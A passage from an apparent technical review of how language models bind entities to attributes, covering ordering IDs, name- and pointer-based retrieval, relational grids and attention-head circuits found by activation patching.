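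Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results, and Qwen used the same mechanism in stories with three characters. In the 70B model, swapping only a small learned subspace of each vector had the same effect as swapping the whole vector. All these tests used stories that the model answered correctly, so they don't cover its errors. Oh and Demberg add some support from passages about boxes. In all but the smallest of their four models, one group of heads mainly carried address-like information and another mainly retrieved the answer.

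If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should then believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose a further lookback for this, in which the sentence about who can see whom gets its own identifier. They took vectors from a story in which the character could see the other's actions and put them into one in which the character could not. Replacing the visibility sentence's vectors in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink, as did replacing the question's vectors after layer 31. In between, the answer changed only when they replaced both. A lookback predicts this, since changing just the address or just the pointer leaves a mismatch. The payload is less certain, but they suspect that it is the rank of the character being observed, based on what happened when they blocked attention between sentences.

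### Two indices for several relations

In the restaurant story, each container holds one drink. A text about products might give four countries for each product:

| | 1. Made in | 2. Designed in | 3. Exported to | 4. Banned in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boot | Mexico | Jordan | Turkey | India |
| 2. Radio | Japan | Brazil | France | Canada |
| 3. Chair | Sweden | Argentina | Australia | Spain |

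The radio's rank narrows the answer to the four countries in the second row, but not to one of them. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) propose that models use a second index for the relation. "Brazil" would carry the pair (2, 2), like the coordinates of a cell in a table.

The researchers generated texts in five domains, including products, jobs and cities, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each text as a short story. They then labelled the vector at every attribute word in layer 15 with its two indices and applied partial least squares regression. Unlike principal component analysis, this method uses the labels to find the directions that vary most closely with them. Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On a plot of the top two directions, the attributes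 formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

The model might answer a direct question such as "Jose is now living in?" by matching a phrase, so Dai and colleagues used an example to indicate the relation instead. In one story, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. The prompt gives "Sean to Perm" as the example, and the model has to supply the corresponding city for Jose. On their account, the model gets the relation index from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose", combines them at the last token, and retrieves Berlin from the matching cell.

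Dai and colleagues tested the account by shifting the relation index at the example, the entity index at the name, or either index at the last token. In both models, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the answer in the new cell rose. Disturbing the attributes' vectors along the grid's directions reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. The shifts are weaker evidence than the restaurant experiments because they report changes in scores, not how often the model switched to the predicted answer.

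The entity index encodes order of mention, but the relation index may encode the type of relation. Dai and colleagues shuffled the attributes of the second and third entities so that their relations no longer appeared in the same order as the first entity's. Directions fitted to the shuffled texts still predicted the indices in the original texts with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. So the relation index depends on the relation, not on where the attribute appears in its entity's description.

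However, each domain in their sample stories introduces its relations in a fixed order, such as birthplace always before current home. The second index could therefore represent the meaning of "lives in" rather than its rank. Another of their results supports this possibility. Attributes with similar relations, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar vectors in the subspace, while those with "hates being" were further away.

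Directions fitted to one domain worked less well in other domains, as expected if the relation index partly encodes meaning. Adding a correction vector improved the predictions. But Dai and colleagues computed a separate correction for each cell, so the correction could reveal which cell an attribute belonged to. In some cases the correction alone predicted the indices better than the uncorrected activations did. The improvement is therefore poor evidence for a single grid shared by all domains.

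Within a domain, the grid hardly depended on whether the text was a bare table, a fixed sentence template or a story, and shifting the indices had similar effects in all three formats. The grid also appeared in stories that introduced all three products before returning to each, which suggests that a later mention reuses the index of the first. The stories were, however, machine-written versions of the same tables. On Re-DocRED, a dataset of real documents, the indices were easier to predict in documents that closely resembled the training examples, and Dai and colleagues did not test whether changing the indices affected the model's answers.

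A model may need further indices for other texts. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) looks for an index that marks the discourse space in which an attribute holds, separately from the entity and its order.

### Independent of names, dependent on arrangement

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes ordering representations as content-independent, which is largely right for names. Alice and Carol get the same rank if each is the first person mentioned in her story. The code also works when the fillers change, since Prakash and colleagues moved pointers between stories with different drinks, and Zhou used one average vector on lists with new names.

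Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found a similar code of only two or three dimensions in the queries and keys of attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. They estimated it from questions about one fixed object, and it still affected attention when the questions were about other objects. But changing the order code moved only part of the attention to another box. The heads also matched the objects' names, through a separate subspace of nine or ten dimensions, and most of the attention moved only when Lee and colleagues changed both. So a code that doesn't depend on the objects' names can work alongside matching by name.

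Reordering the facts changes their ranks, but renaming does not. "Bob lives in Thailand. Alice lives in France" states the same facts as the original passage, yet Bob is now first. The model can still answer correctly because Thailand also moves to first place, but its reliability may change. Zhou's vectors redirected answers to the first fact more easily than to any other, and *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that order codes become unreliable in the middle of long lists. Zhou suggests that this may help explain why reordering the premises of an argument can change a model's reasoning.

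When Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their tests on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct went through similar stages at similar depths, but it encoded the ranks in different subspaces than it had for the restaurant stories. The same algorithm therefore seems to use different vectors in different settings, so a vector for "second" taken from one kind of text may not work in another.

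Models also have to learn to use order. Zhou tested versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. After 5 billion tokens, the change in the model's internal state from one question to another depended on which person the question named. By 42 billion tokens, this change depended on the order of the facts, although the model still answered only about half the questions correctly.

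None of these experiments used tokens absent from the training data. A model presumably has to classify a token as a person's name before giving it the rank of "second person". If the model fails to do this for an unfamiliar token, it could assign the wrong rank or none, even if the later steps don't depend on the specific name.

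## Retrieval from long lists: position, name and pointer

When a model has only two or three pairs to track, rank explains most of its answers, but a contract or a program can contain dozens of names. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups, where a group is the set of items in one clause, such as Ann and ale in "Ann loves ale". It found that models combine rank with two kinds of retrieval that depend on the words themselves.

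They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The ten tasks included finding which box an object is in, which instrument a musician played, and what a Python dictionary contains. They ran all nine models on two of the tasks, and Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten.

### Three ways to find the answer

Suppose the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Before the model can answer, the vector at the last token must contain something that leads to "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider three possibilities:

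- With the positional mechanism, the vector contains the group's place in the list, "fourth", and the model retrieves the drink or food from the fourth group. This is retrieval by ordering ID.
- With the lexical mechanism, it contains the name in the question, "Tim", and the model retrieves whatever goes with Tim.
- With the reflexive mechanism, it contains a pointer to "tea" itself, and the model looks for the word that the pointer picks out.

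The model uses a pointer to the answer because attention only looks backwards. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer, Tim, comes before tea in the text, so the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. A search for a token that goes with tea will therefore not find it. But the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer to Tim. When the question mentions tea, the model can look back at the earlier "tea", copy the pointer and use it to find Tim.

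The researchers tested this route in Gemma 2 2B, which normally got about 98% of the answers right. When the answer came first in its group, blocking attention in layers 8 to 12 from the word in the question to the same word in the list and the token after it cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came after that word in its group, accuracy was still 90% even with attention from the word in the question to every list item blocked in every layer. The lexical mechanism explains the difference, because it can take the name directly from the question.

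### Prompts that separate the mechanisms

In an ordinary text, the place, the name and the pointer all lead to the same word. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts like this one:

| | Original prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second group | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third group | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
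| Fourth group | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The researchers ran the model on the source prompt, saved the vector at the last token and copied it into the same point of the model's run on the original prompt. That vector could contain "second group", "Ann" or a pointer to "pie". In the original list, the second group leads to jam, Ann to ale and the pointer to pie. If the model still answers "tea", the patch had no effect.

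In Gemma 2 2B, the vector at the last token contains this information in layers 16 to 18 and the answer in later layers, so the researchers patched each model at the last layer before retrieval.

The answer "pie" is still ambiguous, because the vector might already have contained the word itself rather than a pointer to it. To rule this out, a control test used a source prompt whose answer was missing from the original list, such as "cod" in "Ann loves cod". A vector containing the answer would make the model say "cod", whereas a pointer to cod would have nothing to point to. At the usual layer, Gemma 2 2B did not give the missing word. One layer later it did, so the model was not just avoiding words that were absent from the list. When the name or the pointer had no match in the original list, the model used position alone.

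### The middle of the list

With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when the patched vector indicated a group at the start or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it indicated a middle group. Many of the answers that none of the mechanisms predicted came from groups near the indicated one, and they became rarer with distance. A vector that means "tenth" might therefore lead to the ninth or eleventh item. Similarly, probes on the activations could easily tell the first and last groups apart from the others, but the vectors for middle groups overlapped, and the overlap increased as the list grew.

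Longer lists also make the text longer, so length alone could have caused the blurring. To check, the researchers padded shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the lists of 20. The results hardly changed, which suggests that the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens. Mixing 12 phrasings in the same list also made little difference.

Where position was unreliable, the name and the pointer determined more of the answers. The model relied mainly on the pointer when the answer came first in its group and on the name when it came last. In groups of three, it used both when the answer was in the middle. This pattern fits the explanation based on tokens attending to earlier tokens.

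However, counting only the model's top answer can understate the effect of position. A blurred signal for "tenth" may seldom make the tenth item the top answer, but it can still rule out most of the list. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) includes the choice of metric among the method's pitfalls. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also measured how the model divided its probability among all the items and fitted a formula to the result.

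### The combined formula

The formula gives the item in group i a score with three terms:

Y_i = w_P · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L · [i = i_L] + w_R · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups indicated by the position, the name and the pointer. In the example they are 2, 1 and 3. N is a Gaussian centred on i_P, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the name and the pointer each raise the score of only one group. The weights w_L and w_R can vary with the group they apply to. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

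The width of the bell curve, σ, depends on where the indicated group is in a list of n groups:

σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The researchers estimated α, β, γ and the weights from the patching results. The fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

A calculation with made-up weights (w_P = 10, w_L = 1.5, w_R = 1) shows why width matters by comparing a narrow curve (σ = 0.5) with a wide one (σ = 2).

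| | ale | jam | pie | tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, narrow curve | 1.1 | 8.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Position, wide curve | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Name | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with narrow curve | 2.6 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Total with wide curve | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Probability with narrow curve | under 1% | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Probability with wide curve | 50% | 14% | 30% | 6% |

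With the narrow curve, position easily outweighs the other signals and the model answers "jam". The wide curve has the same total area but a much lower peak, so a modest contribution from the name is enough to make "ale" the most likely answer, even though the name and pointer are the same in both cases.

To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R in a list of 20, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They measured fit with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. For Gemma 2 2B on the music task, the average scores were:

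| Prediction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.95 |
| Full formula, but with position as a single peak | 0.85 |
| Bell curve for position, without name or pointer | 0.76 |
| Name and pointer, without position | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position as a single peak, without name or pointer | 0.44 |

The earlier view, that models retrieve items by position alone, gets the lowest score, 0.44. It scores below a uniform guess because it puts all the probability on one group, which is a poor prediction whenever the model spreads its answers across groups. Blurring the position accounts for much of the improvement, raising the score to 0.76. Adding the name and the pointer raises it to 0.95.

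The fit was about as good for Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.92 to 0.95 on two tasks. These figures compare averages over many prompts, so they don't mean the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula also leaves out some interactions, such as the name having a stronger effect when its group was close to the one indicated by position and a weaker effect when it was close to the one indicated by the pointer.

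Lee and colleagues used a different method and found separate subspaces for order and names, which supports two of the three mechanisms. When they divided one head's attention scores between the two subspaces, names seemed to contribute more than order, but part of the scores remained unexplained.

### Filler text and the lost middle

Real documents rarely list facts one after another, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 filler sentences without any entities to track, such as "this is a known fact", and put them between the groups. With a moderate amount of filler, Gemma 2 2B behaved much as before. As the filler increased, the name had less effect and position had slightly more, although the positional information also became less precise. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, while more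 remained for the second half.

The researchers suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long context, an effect known as "lost in the middle". If the name loses influence while position gets noisier, the model has no reliable way to find a middle item. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the researchers did not test whether strengthening either mechanism would prevent the errors.

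Models' errors without patching only partly fit this account. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists of names with a task for each, followed by 256 tokens of filler and a question about one name. In all seven models they analysed, an item's position in the list helped predict errors, while overlap between the names' vectors added almost nothing. But the models did best on early items and did not improve towards the end of the list. When they were wrong, they chose a neighbouring item no more often than expected by chance. The filler may have removed an advantage for late items, though the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

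Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that accuracy alone can't show whether a model has lost the items it gets wrong or still contains them but fails to retrieve them.

### Different designs, different mixtures

The nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* all use rotary position embeddings in every layer, but many newer models handle position differently from layer to layer. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models, including nine with these hybrid designs. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each mechanism in four of them, averaged over 29 combinations of task and question.

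| Model | Design | Position | Name | Pointer | None of these | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | rotary throughout | 46 | 8 | 16 | 22 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rotary throughout | 24 | 23 | 17 | 27 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | hybrid | 21 | 20 | 43 | 15 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 2B | hybrid | 17 | 33 | 28 | 19 | 3 |

Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 models that use rotary embeddings throughout, though sometimes by a small margin. In every hybrid model, the name or the pointer was more common than position. All three mechanisms therefore occur well beyond the original nine models, but the proportions found in those nine do not generalize.

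Because these models also differ in size and training data, Enouen and Galhotra isolated the effect of the design by comparing models with 665 million parameters and the same training settings. One had rotary embeddings in every layer. Another had them only in layers that look back at most 128 tokens, while its other layers could see the whole text but had no position encoding. In the box task, both models relied mainly on the name, but the ratio of positional answers to the other two kinds was 0.30 in the first model and 0.14 in the second. A probe for an item's place in the list was 95% accurate in the first model and 83% in the second, while a probe for the object in the box was 99% accurate in both. The restricted design seems to make it harder for a model to form ordering IDs.

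Retrieval that relies on names is less accurate when the names are alike. Enouen and Galhotra hid four numbers in a long text, each with a four-word label, and asked for one of them. When the labels had no words in common, the standard model got 97% right and the restricted one 88%. When the labels shared two words, the standard model got 85% and the restricted one 57%. The restricted model was much better at returning several numbers for the same label, scoring 81 to the standard model's 35.

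A third model complicates the comparison. It had short-range layers but kept rotary embeddings throughout, and it also did worse than the standard model on similar labels, although it did not rely more on names. If the explanation is right, making the names in a list more alike should cause more trouble for a model that relies on names, since the renaming leaves every rank unchanged.

### What patching can show

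Patching provides good evidence that the models use all three kinds of information in the tested prompts, because each mechanism would produce a different answer. The copied vector changed the answer to a particular word, which could then be matched to a mechanism.

The percentages come from prompts in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position, name and pointer disagree. They show how a model resolves that conflict, which may differ from how much each mechanism contributes in ordinary text, where the three agree. When the researchers made position agree with either the name or the pointer, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the item that both indicated.

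Patching can also put a model into a state that it never reaches on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, repeated Feng and Steinhardt's method of adding average differences and found that the altered vectors differed from the model's natural ones. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it could also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and the expected answer would then come from the wrong mechanism. The patches in *Mixing Mechanisms* are less exposed to this problem because they copy whole vectors that the model produced, although from a different list.

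Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this danger by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on ordinary test prompts, but some interventions activated them and still produced the expected answer. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual units. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the direction the model normally uses and had their method search for another one to change. Their tests covered grammar and pronouns, not binding, and could not reliably detect pathways in which each unit stayed within its normal range.

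Small changes to the prompt may also change the mechanism. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies texts in which someone removes an object from a box. In Gemma models, the removal also affected other boxes, in a way that suggested a blurred positional signal. This effect mostly or entirely disappeared when the prompt began with two worked examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the phrasing and added filler, but they still built their lists from templates, using words from sets of 23 to 80 items. They did not test whether the same mixture operates in a novel or a legal document, where facts about one person may be pages apart.

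Experiments on finished models also can't show how the mechanisms arose, though comparisons between models give some clues. A model's design and training on images both affect the mixture of mechanisms. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that training on images shifted models from positional towards lexical retrieval. Enouen and Galhotra did not follow the mechanisms through training, and it remains unknown whether large models learn all three together or add the name and the pointer once retrieval by position starts to fail.

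## Attention-head circuits that track and update variables

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. Circuits for binding consist mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens. The first studies of these circuits date from 2023 and 2024, before most of the work on binding codes, and later experiments have revised some of their conclusions.

### Heads that copy a variable's value

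Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, looked for the part of LLaMA-13B that retrieves a variable's value in simple arithmetic. If x is 45 and y is 21, a model completing "x + y =" could first copy 45 to the last token and then add. The researchers set two requirements for the components that do the copying, illustrated here with the same numbers:

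- Value dependence: if the components' outputs come from a prompt in which x is 65, the model should answer 86 instead of 66.
- Operation invariance: if the outputs come from a prompt that subtracts y instead of adding it, the answer should stay at 66, because x is 45 in both prompts.

The second requirement excludes components that carry the final result. These would meet the first requirement, but they would change the answer to 24 when the other prompt uses subtraction.

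To find the components, Davies and colleagues gave each of the model's 1,640 attention heads and MLPs a weight w between 0 and 1. The weight mixed the component's normal output v with its output v′ from the other prompt:

mixed output = w·v + (1 − w)·v′

They adjusted the weights to meet both requirements while replacing as few components as possible, then rounded each weight to 0 or 1. This left nine attention heads and one MLP to replace. On new problems, replacing their outputs gave the answer for the new x in 84% of cases, and left the answer unchanged in 82% of cases where only the operation differed. Without the second requirement, they ended up with ten MLPs, mostly in late layers, which scored 93% on the first test but only 11% on the second.

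The original ten components also worked for multiplication, which the search had not included, scoring 84% and 91%. The study used only 90 test examples and counted an answer as correct if its first digit was right. It varied the value and the operation but not the variable's name, so we don't know whether the same heads would retrieve the value if x were called q.

### Finding an object in a box

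Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced a longer route in Llama-7B. Their prompts describe seven boxes with randomly chosen letters: "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on, ending with "Box F contains the". They used path patching, which replaces only what one component sends to another. Starting from the output, they worked backwards to find the connections whose replacement most reduced the probability of the correct object. In the order in which information flows, the circuit has four groups of heads:

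1. Structure readers, at the first "F", collect information from the clause about that box.
2. Position detectors, at the second "F", read this information from the first one and work out the object's place in the list.
3. Position transmitters copy the place to the last token of the prompt.
4. Value fetchers, also at the last token, use the place to attend to "apple" and copy it into the output.

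To test what each group encodes, Prakash and colleagues patched the heads between prompts with different boxes and objects. For example, one prompt might ask about its first object, the document, and another about its third, the computer. When they copied the outputs of the position heads from the second prompt into the first, the model tended to answer "cross", the third object in the first prompt. The copied outputs therefore carried a place in the list, or ordering ID, rather than a box's letter or an object's name. About 70% of the detectors and transmitters encoded place this way.

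The structure readers did not respond clearly to any of these tests, so the researchers named them after their attention patterns, which can be misleading. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined the five heads in Pythia 1B that a search for binding patterns ranked highest. These heads attended mainly to the start of the text and gave the correct city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one.

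The whole box circuit has 72 heads. To measure how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output and left the MLPs running. They then tested the same heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B.

| Model | Additional training | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Share recovered |
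|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, few weights changed | 0.82 | 0.73 | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights changed | 0.82 | 0.72 | 88% |

Guessing among the boxes would score 0.14, and random sets of heads the same size as the circuit scored 0.01 or less. Later work found that models also retrieve items by name and by pointer, so this circuit, which relies on position, is probably only part of how models do the task in longer lists.

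### What training on mathematics changed

Arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task from 0.66 to 0.82, although the training data contained no boxes. Part of the gain came from the original circuit, since the same 72 heads scored 0.73 in Goat-7B. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the circuit search in the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of about 175 heads that included most of the original ones, and the added heads performed the same functions.

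They also copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B as both processed the same prompt. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's full accuracy. But those outputs contain the answer, so copying them from a more accurate model should help no matter which part of the model fine-tuning improved. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy substantially, and this result is more informative because those outputs mostly encode a place in the list. The two models' internal codes must therefore be similar enough for Llama-7B's later layers to use the copied outputs.

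The benefit of arithmetic training did not carry over to a harder version of the task. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested models on texts in which people add, remove and move objects. When at least one operation had affected the box in question, Llama-7B was right 4.3% of the time and FLoat-7B 5.9%, neither better than a random baseline. When no operation had affected it, Llama-7B was right 98% of the time and FLoat-7B 89%. In other pairs of models, additional training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit, while additional training on code generally helped. However, the code datasets were often much larger, so the amount of training may explain some of the difference.

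Fine-tuning may also change circuits more when a model starts out bad at the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, 2025) trained models on arithmetic problems that the models initially got wrong, and compared the circuits before and after. The components stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the box result.

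However, different connections can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits for copying sequences in four bands of token frequency. The circuits had different connections, but the connections specific to one band worked nearly as well for the others, and those shared by at least three bands recovered 99% or more of the accuracy in all but the smallest model. Wang and colleagues' comparison of connections therefore can't show whether fine-tuning replaced the mechanism or only changed its connections.

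### Swapping, adding and removing objects

Oh and Demberg added a swap to the 2024 box task, in which nothing moves. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Someone swaps the items in Boxes S and R, and the model has to say what Box R contains. A model could update its bindings as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could keep the original bindings and apply the swap when the question arrives. In the second case, the question about Box R leads to the first binding ID, the swap changes this to the second, and the second leads to "sock" in the original description.

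Their results favour the second account. Information about the sock travelled directly from the original mention of the word to the answer, not through an updated vector for Box R. Oh and Demberg also took vectors from a prompt with a different outcome and inserted them at two points. Inserting them at the full stop after the swap had a limited effect, mainly on one box, while inserting them at the colon after "Answer" had a stronger and more consistent effect on questions about all three. The model has some information about the swap beforehand, but it mostly computes the new binding when it retrieves the answer.

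The heads form a chain like the 2024 circuit, with an extra group that passes on information from the swap sentence. One group at the colon, the dereferencers, selects where to retrieve the object from. When the researchers replaced only these heads' attention weights in Gemma 2 9B with those from a prompt that pointed to the first object, the score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79. The same change to the heads that fetch the answer raised it by 2.17.

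| Model | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

These accuracies measure only whether the correct object outscores the other candidates, not by how much. In Gemma 2 9B, the correct object's average lead fell from 8.87 in the full model to 2.76 in the circuit, so components outside the circuit contribute much of the model's confidence.

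The dereferencers are the heads whose queries and keys the researchers shifted from one binding ID to another. In every model except Gemma 3 12B, shifting only the keys at the box letters redirected attention but hardly affected the answer. Shifting the keys at the objects affected the answer, though only slightly in the smaller Llama. Tracing the information in prompts with more boxes and a second, irrelevant swap gave similar results, but the researchers derived the circuit from prompts with one swap and single-token objects.

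*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reaches the same conclusion about timing for other operations. At the last token of the prompt, probes on CodeLlama-13B could identify the contents of the box the prompt asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, but they located objects across all the boxes less than 30% of the time. For "put the watch into Box 1", the model used a circuit with the same four stages as the 2024 circuit. The early stages used mostly different heads, but both circuits encoded order in the same subspace.

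For removal, the model instead marked the object's word as removed without tying the mark to a box, so the researchers predicted several errors. One test put a hat in Box 3 and then told the model to remove the hat from Box 0, which should change nothing. CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When two boxes each held a pill and one was removed, the models also dropped the other pill in 56% and 27% of cases. Erasing the mark at a single layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of these failures. The second error would presumably be rarer if one pill were called a "tablet", so the choice of name would matter for removal even though the circuit for adding objects relies on order.

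### Replacing the letters A to D

Multiple-choice questions can directly test renaming because the letters are arbitrary labels for the answers. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. On a broad test of knowledge, it chose the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version got 26%, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. The smaller model could apparently identify some correct answers but not link them to their letters.

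In the large model, some heads move information from the text of the correct answer to the last token. "Correct letter" heads then use it to attend to the matching letter and copy that letter into the output. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could compress these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without reducing performance. They suspected that the three dimensions encoded "Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work just as well with other labels.

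To test this, they patched the compressed attention between questions and measured how much of the loss it recovered. The loss is higher when the model gives the correct label less probability. Changing the punctuation between options made little difference. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the patch recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly even without patching, and the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute at all. The number test also required a different prompt format, so the labels may not be the only cause.

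The queries and keys for random letters pointed in roughly the same directions as those for A to D, but they were shorter, which makes attention less concentrated. Suppose the correct label scores 4 and the three others score 0. The softmax then gives the correct label 95% of the attention. Halving the lengths of both the query and the key reduces its score to 1 and its share to 48%, which is still the largest share. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads combine a general code for order with information about particular letters, possibly because lists labelled A to D are much more common in training data. Other heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, whatever the answer.

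Later models cope better with unusual labels, though some favour familiar ones first. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) labelled the options Q, Z, R and X. In questions that the models answered correctly, the middle layers of Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first favoured A, B, C or D, none of which was in the prompt. The models switched abruptly to the new letters, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. In Olmo, layer 24 was decisive when the answer moved to another position, and layer 29 when the labels changed. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the earlier layer encodes the answer's position and the later one encodes the label at that position.

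Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated choosing an answer from binding it to a letter by shuffling the letters while keeping the answers in order. Right after the last option, probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B could identify the position of the chosen answer, but they could not identify its new letter until near the point where the model had to output it. Patching the information that the probes used had almost no effect right after the last option but a large effect just before the answer, so the early signal may not be what the model uses.

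After the shuffle, the vectors at the letters in Llama still reflected mainly the order of the options. In Qwen, their arrangement changed substantially, which suggests that its code for position is mixed with the letters' alphabetical order.

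## Attention heads that turn tokens into abstract symbols

The heads that track boxes and variables retrieve an item by its name or its place in a list. Other tasks depend only on how the words in a text relate to each other. In "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun", the last word repeats the first, so "cup hat" should continue with "cup". Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used puzzles like this in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* to look for attention heads that represent a token's role in a pattern.

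Their patterns were ABA and ABB. Each prompt had two complete examples and an incomplete third, made of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. No two examples in a prompt shared a token. One ABA prompt looks like this:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The answer is "ks". Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on which ones usually go together. An ordinary induction head wouldn't help either, because it would look for what followed "^" earlier in the prompt, which was a different token each time and never "ks". Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, still got 95% of 2,000 prompts right. Marcus and colleagues used similar patterns in a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants, which researchers have cited as evidence that people process symbols.

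### From tokens to roles and back

Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head solve the puzzle in turn:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the last token of each complete example. At the second "iac", they find the match with the first "iac" and write the role A into the residual stream. They do the same at the second "ptest".
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the final "^". They attend to the ends of the two examples, find the role A at both, and predict that A comes next.
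3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, also work at the final "^". They find the token with role A in the incomplete example and copy "ks" into the output.

In an ABB prompt, the last token of each example matches the second, so the predicted role is B and the retrieval heads copy "ixe".

The abstraction heads have the unusual job. An attention head normally copies information about the token it attends to, but these heads have to compare tokens without copying them. Yang and colleagues took the idea from the Abstractor, a variant of the transformer that researchers designed for learning relations. The difference is in the value vectors:

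ordinary head: output = Σ aⱼ · v(token j)

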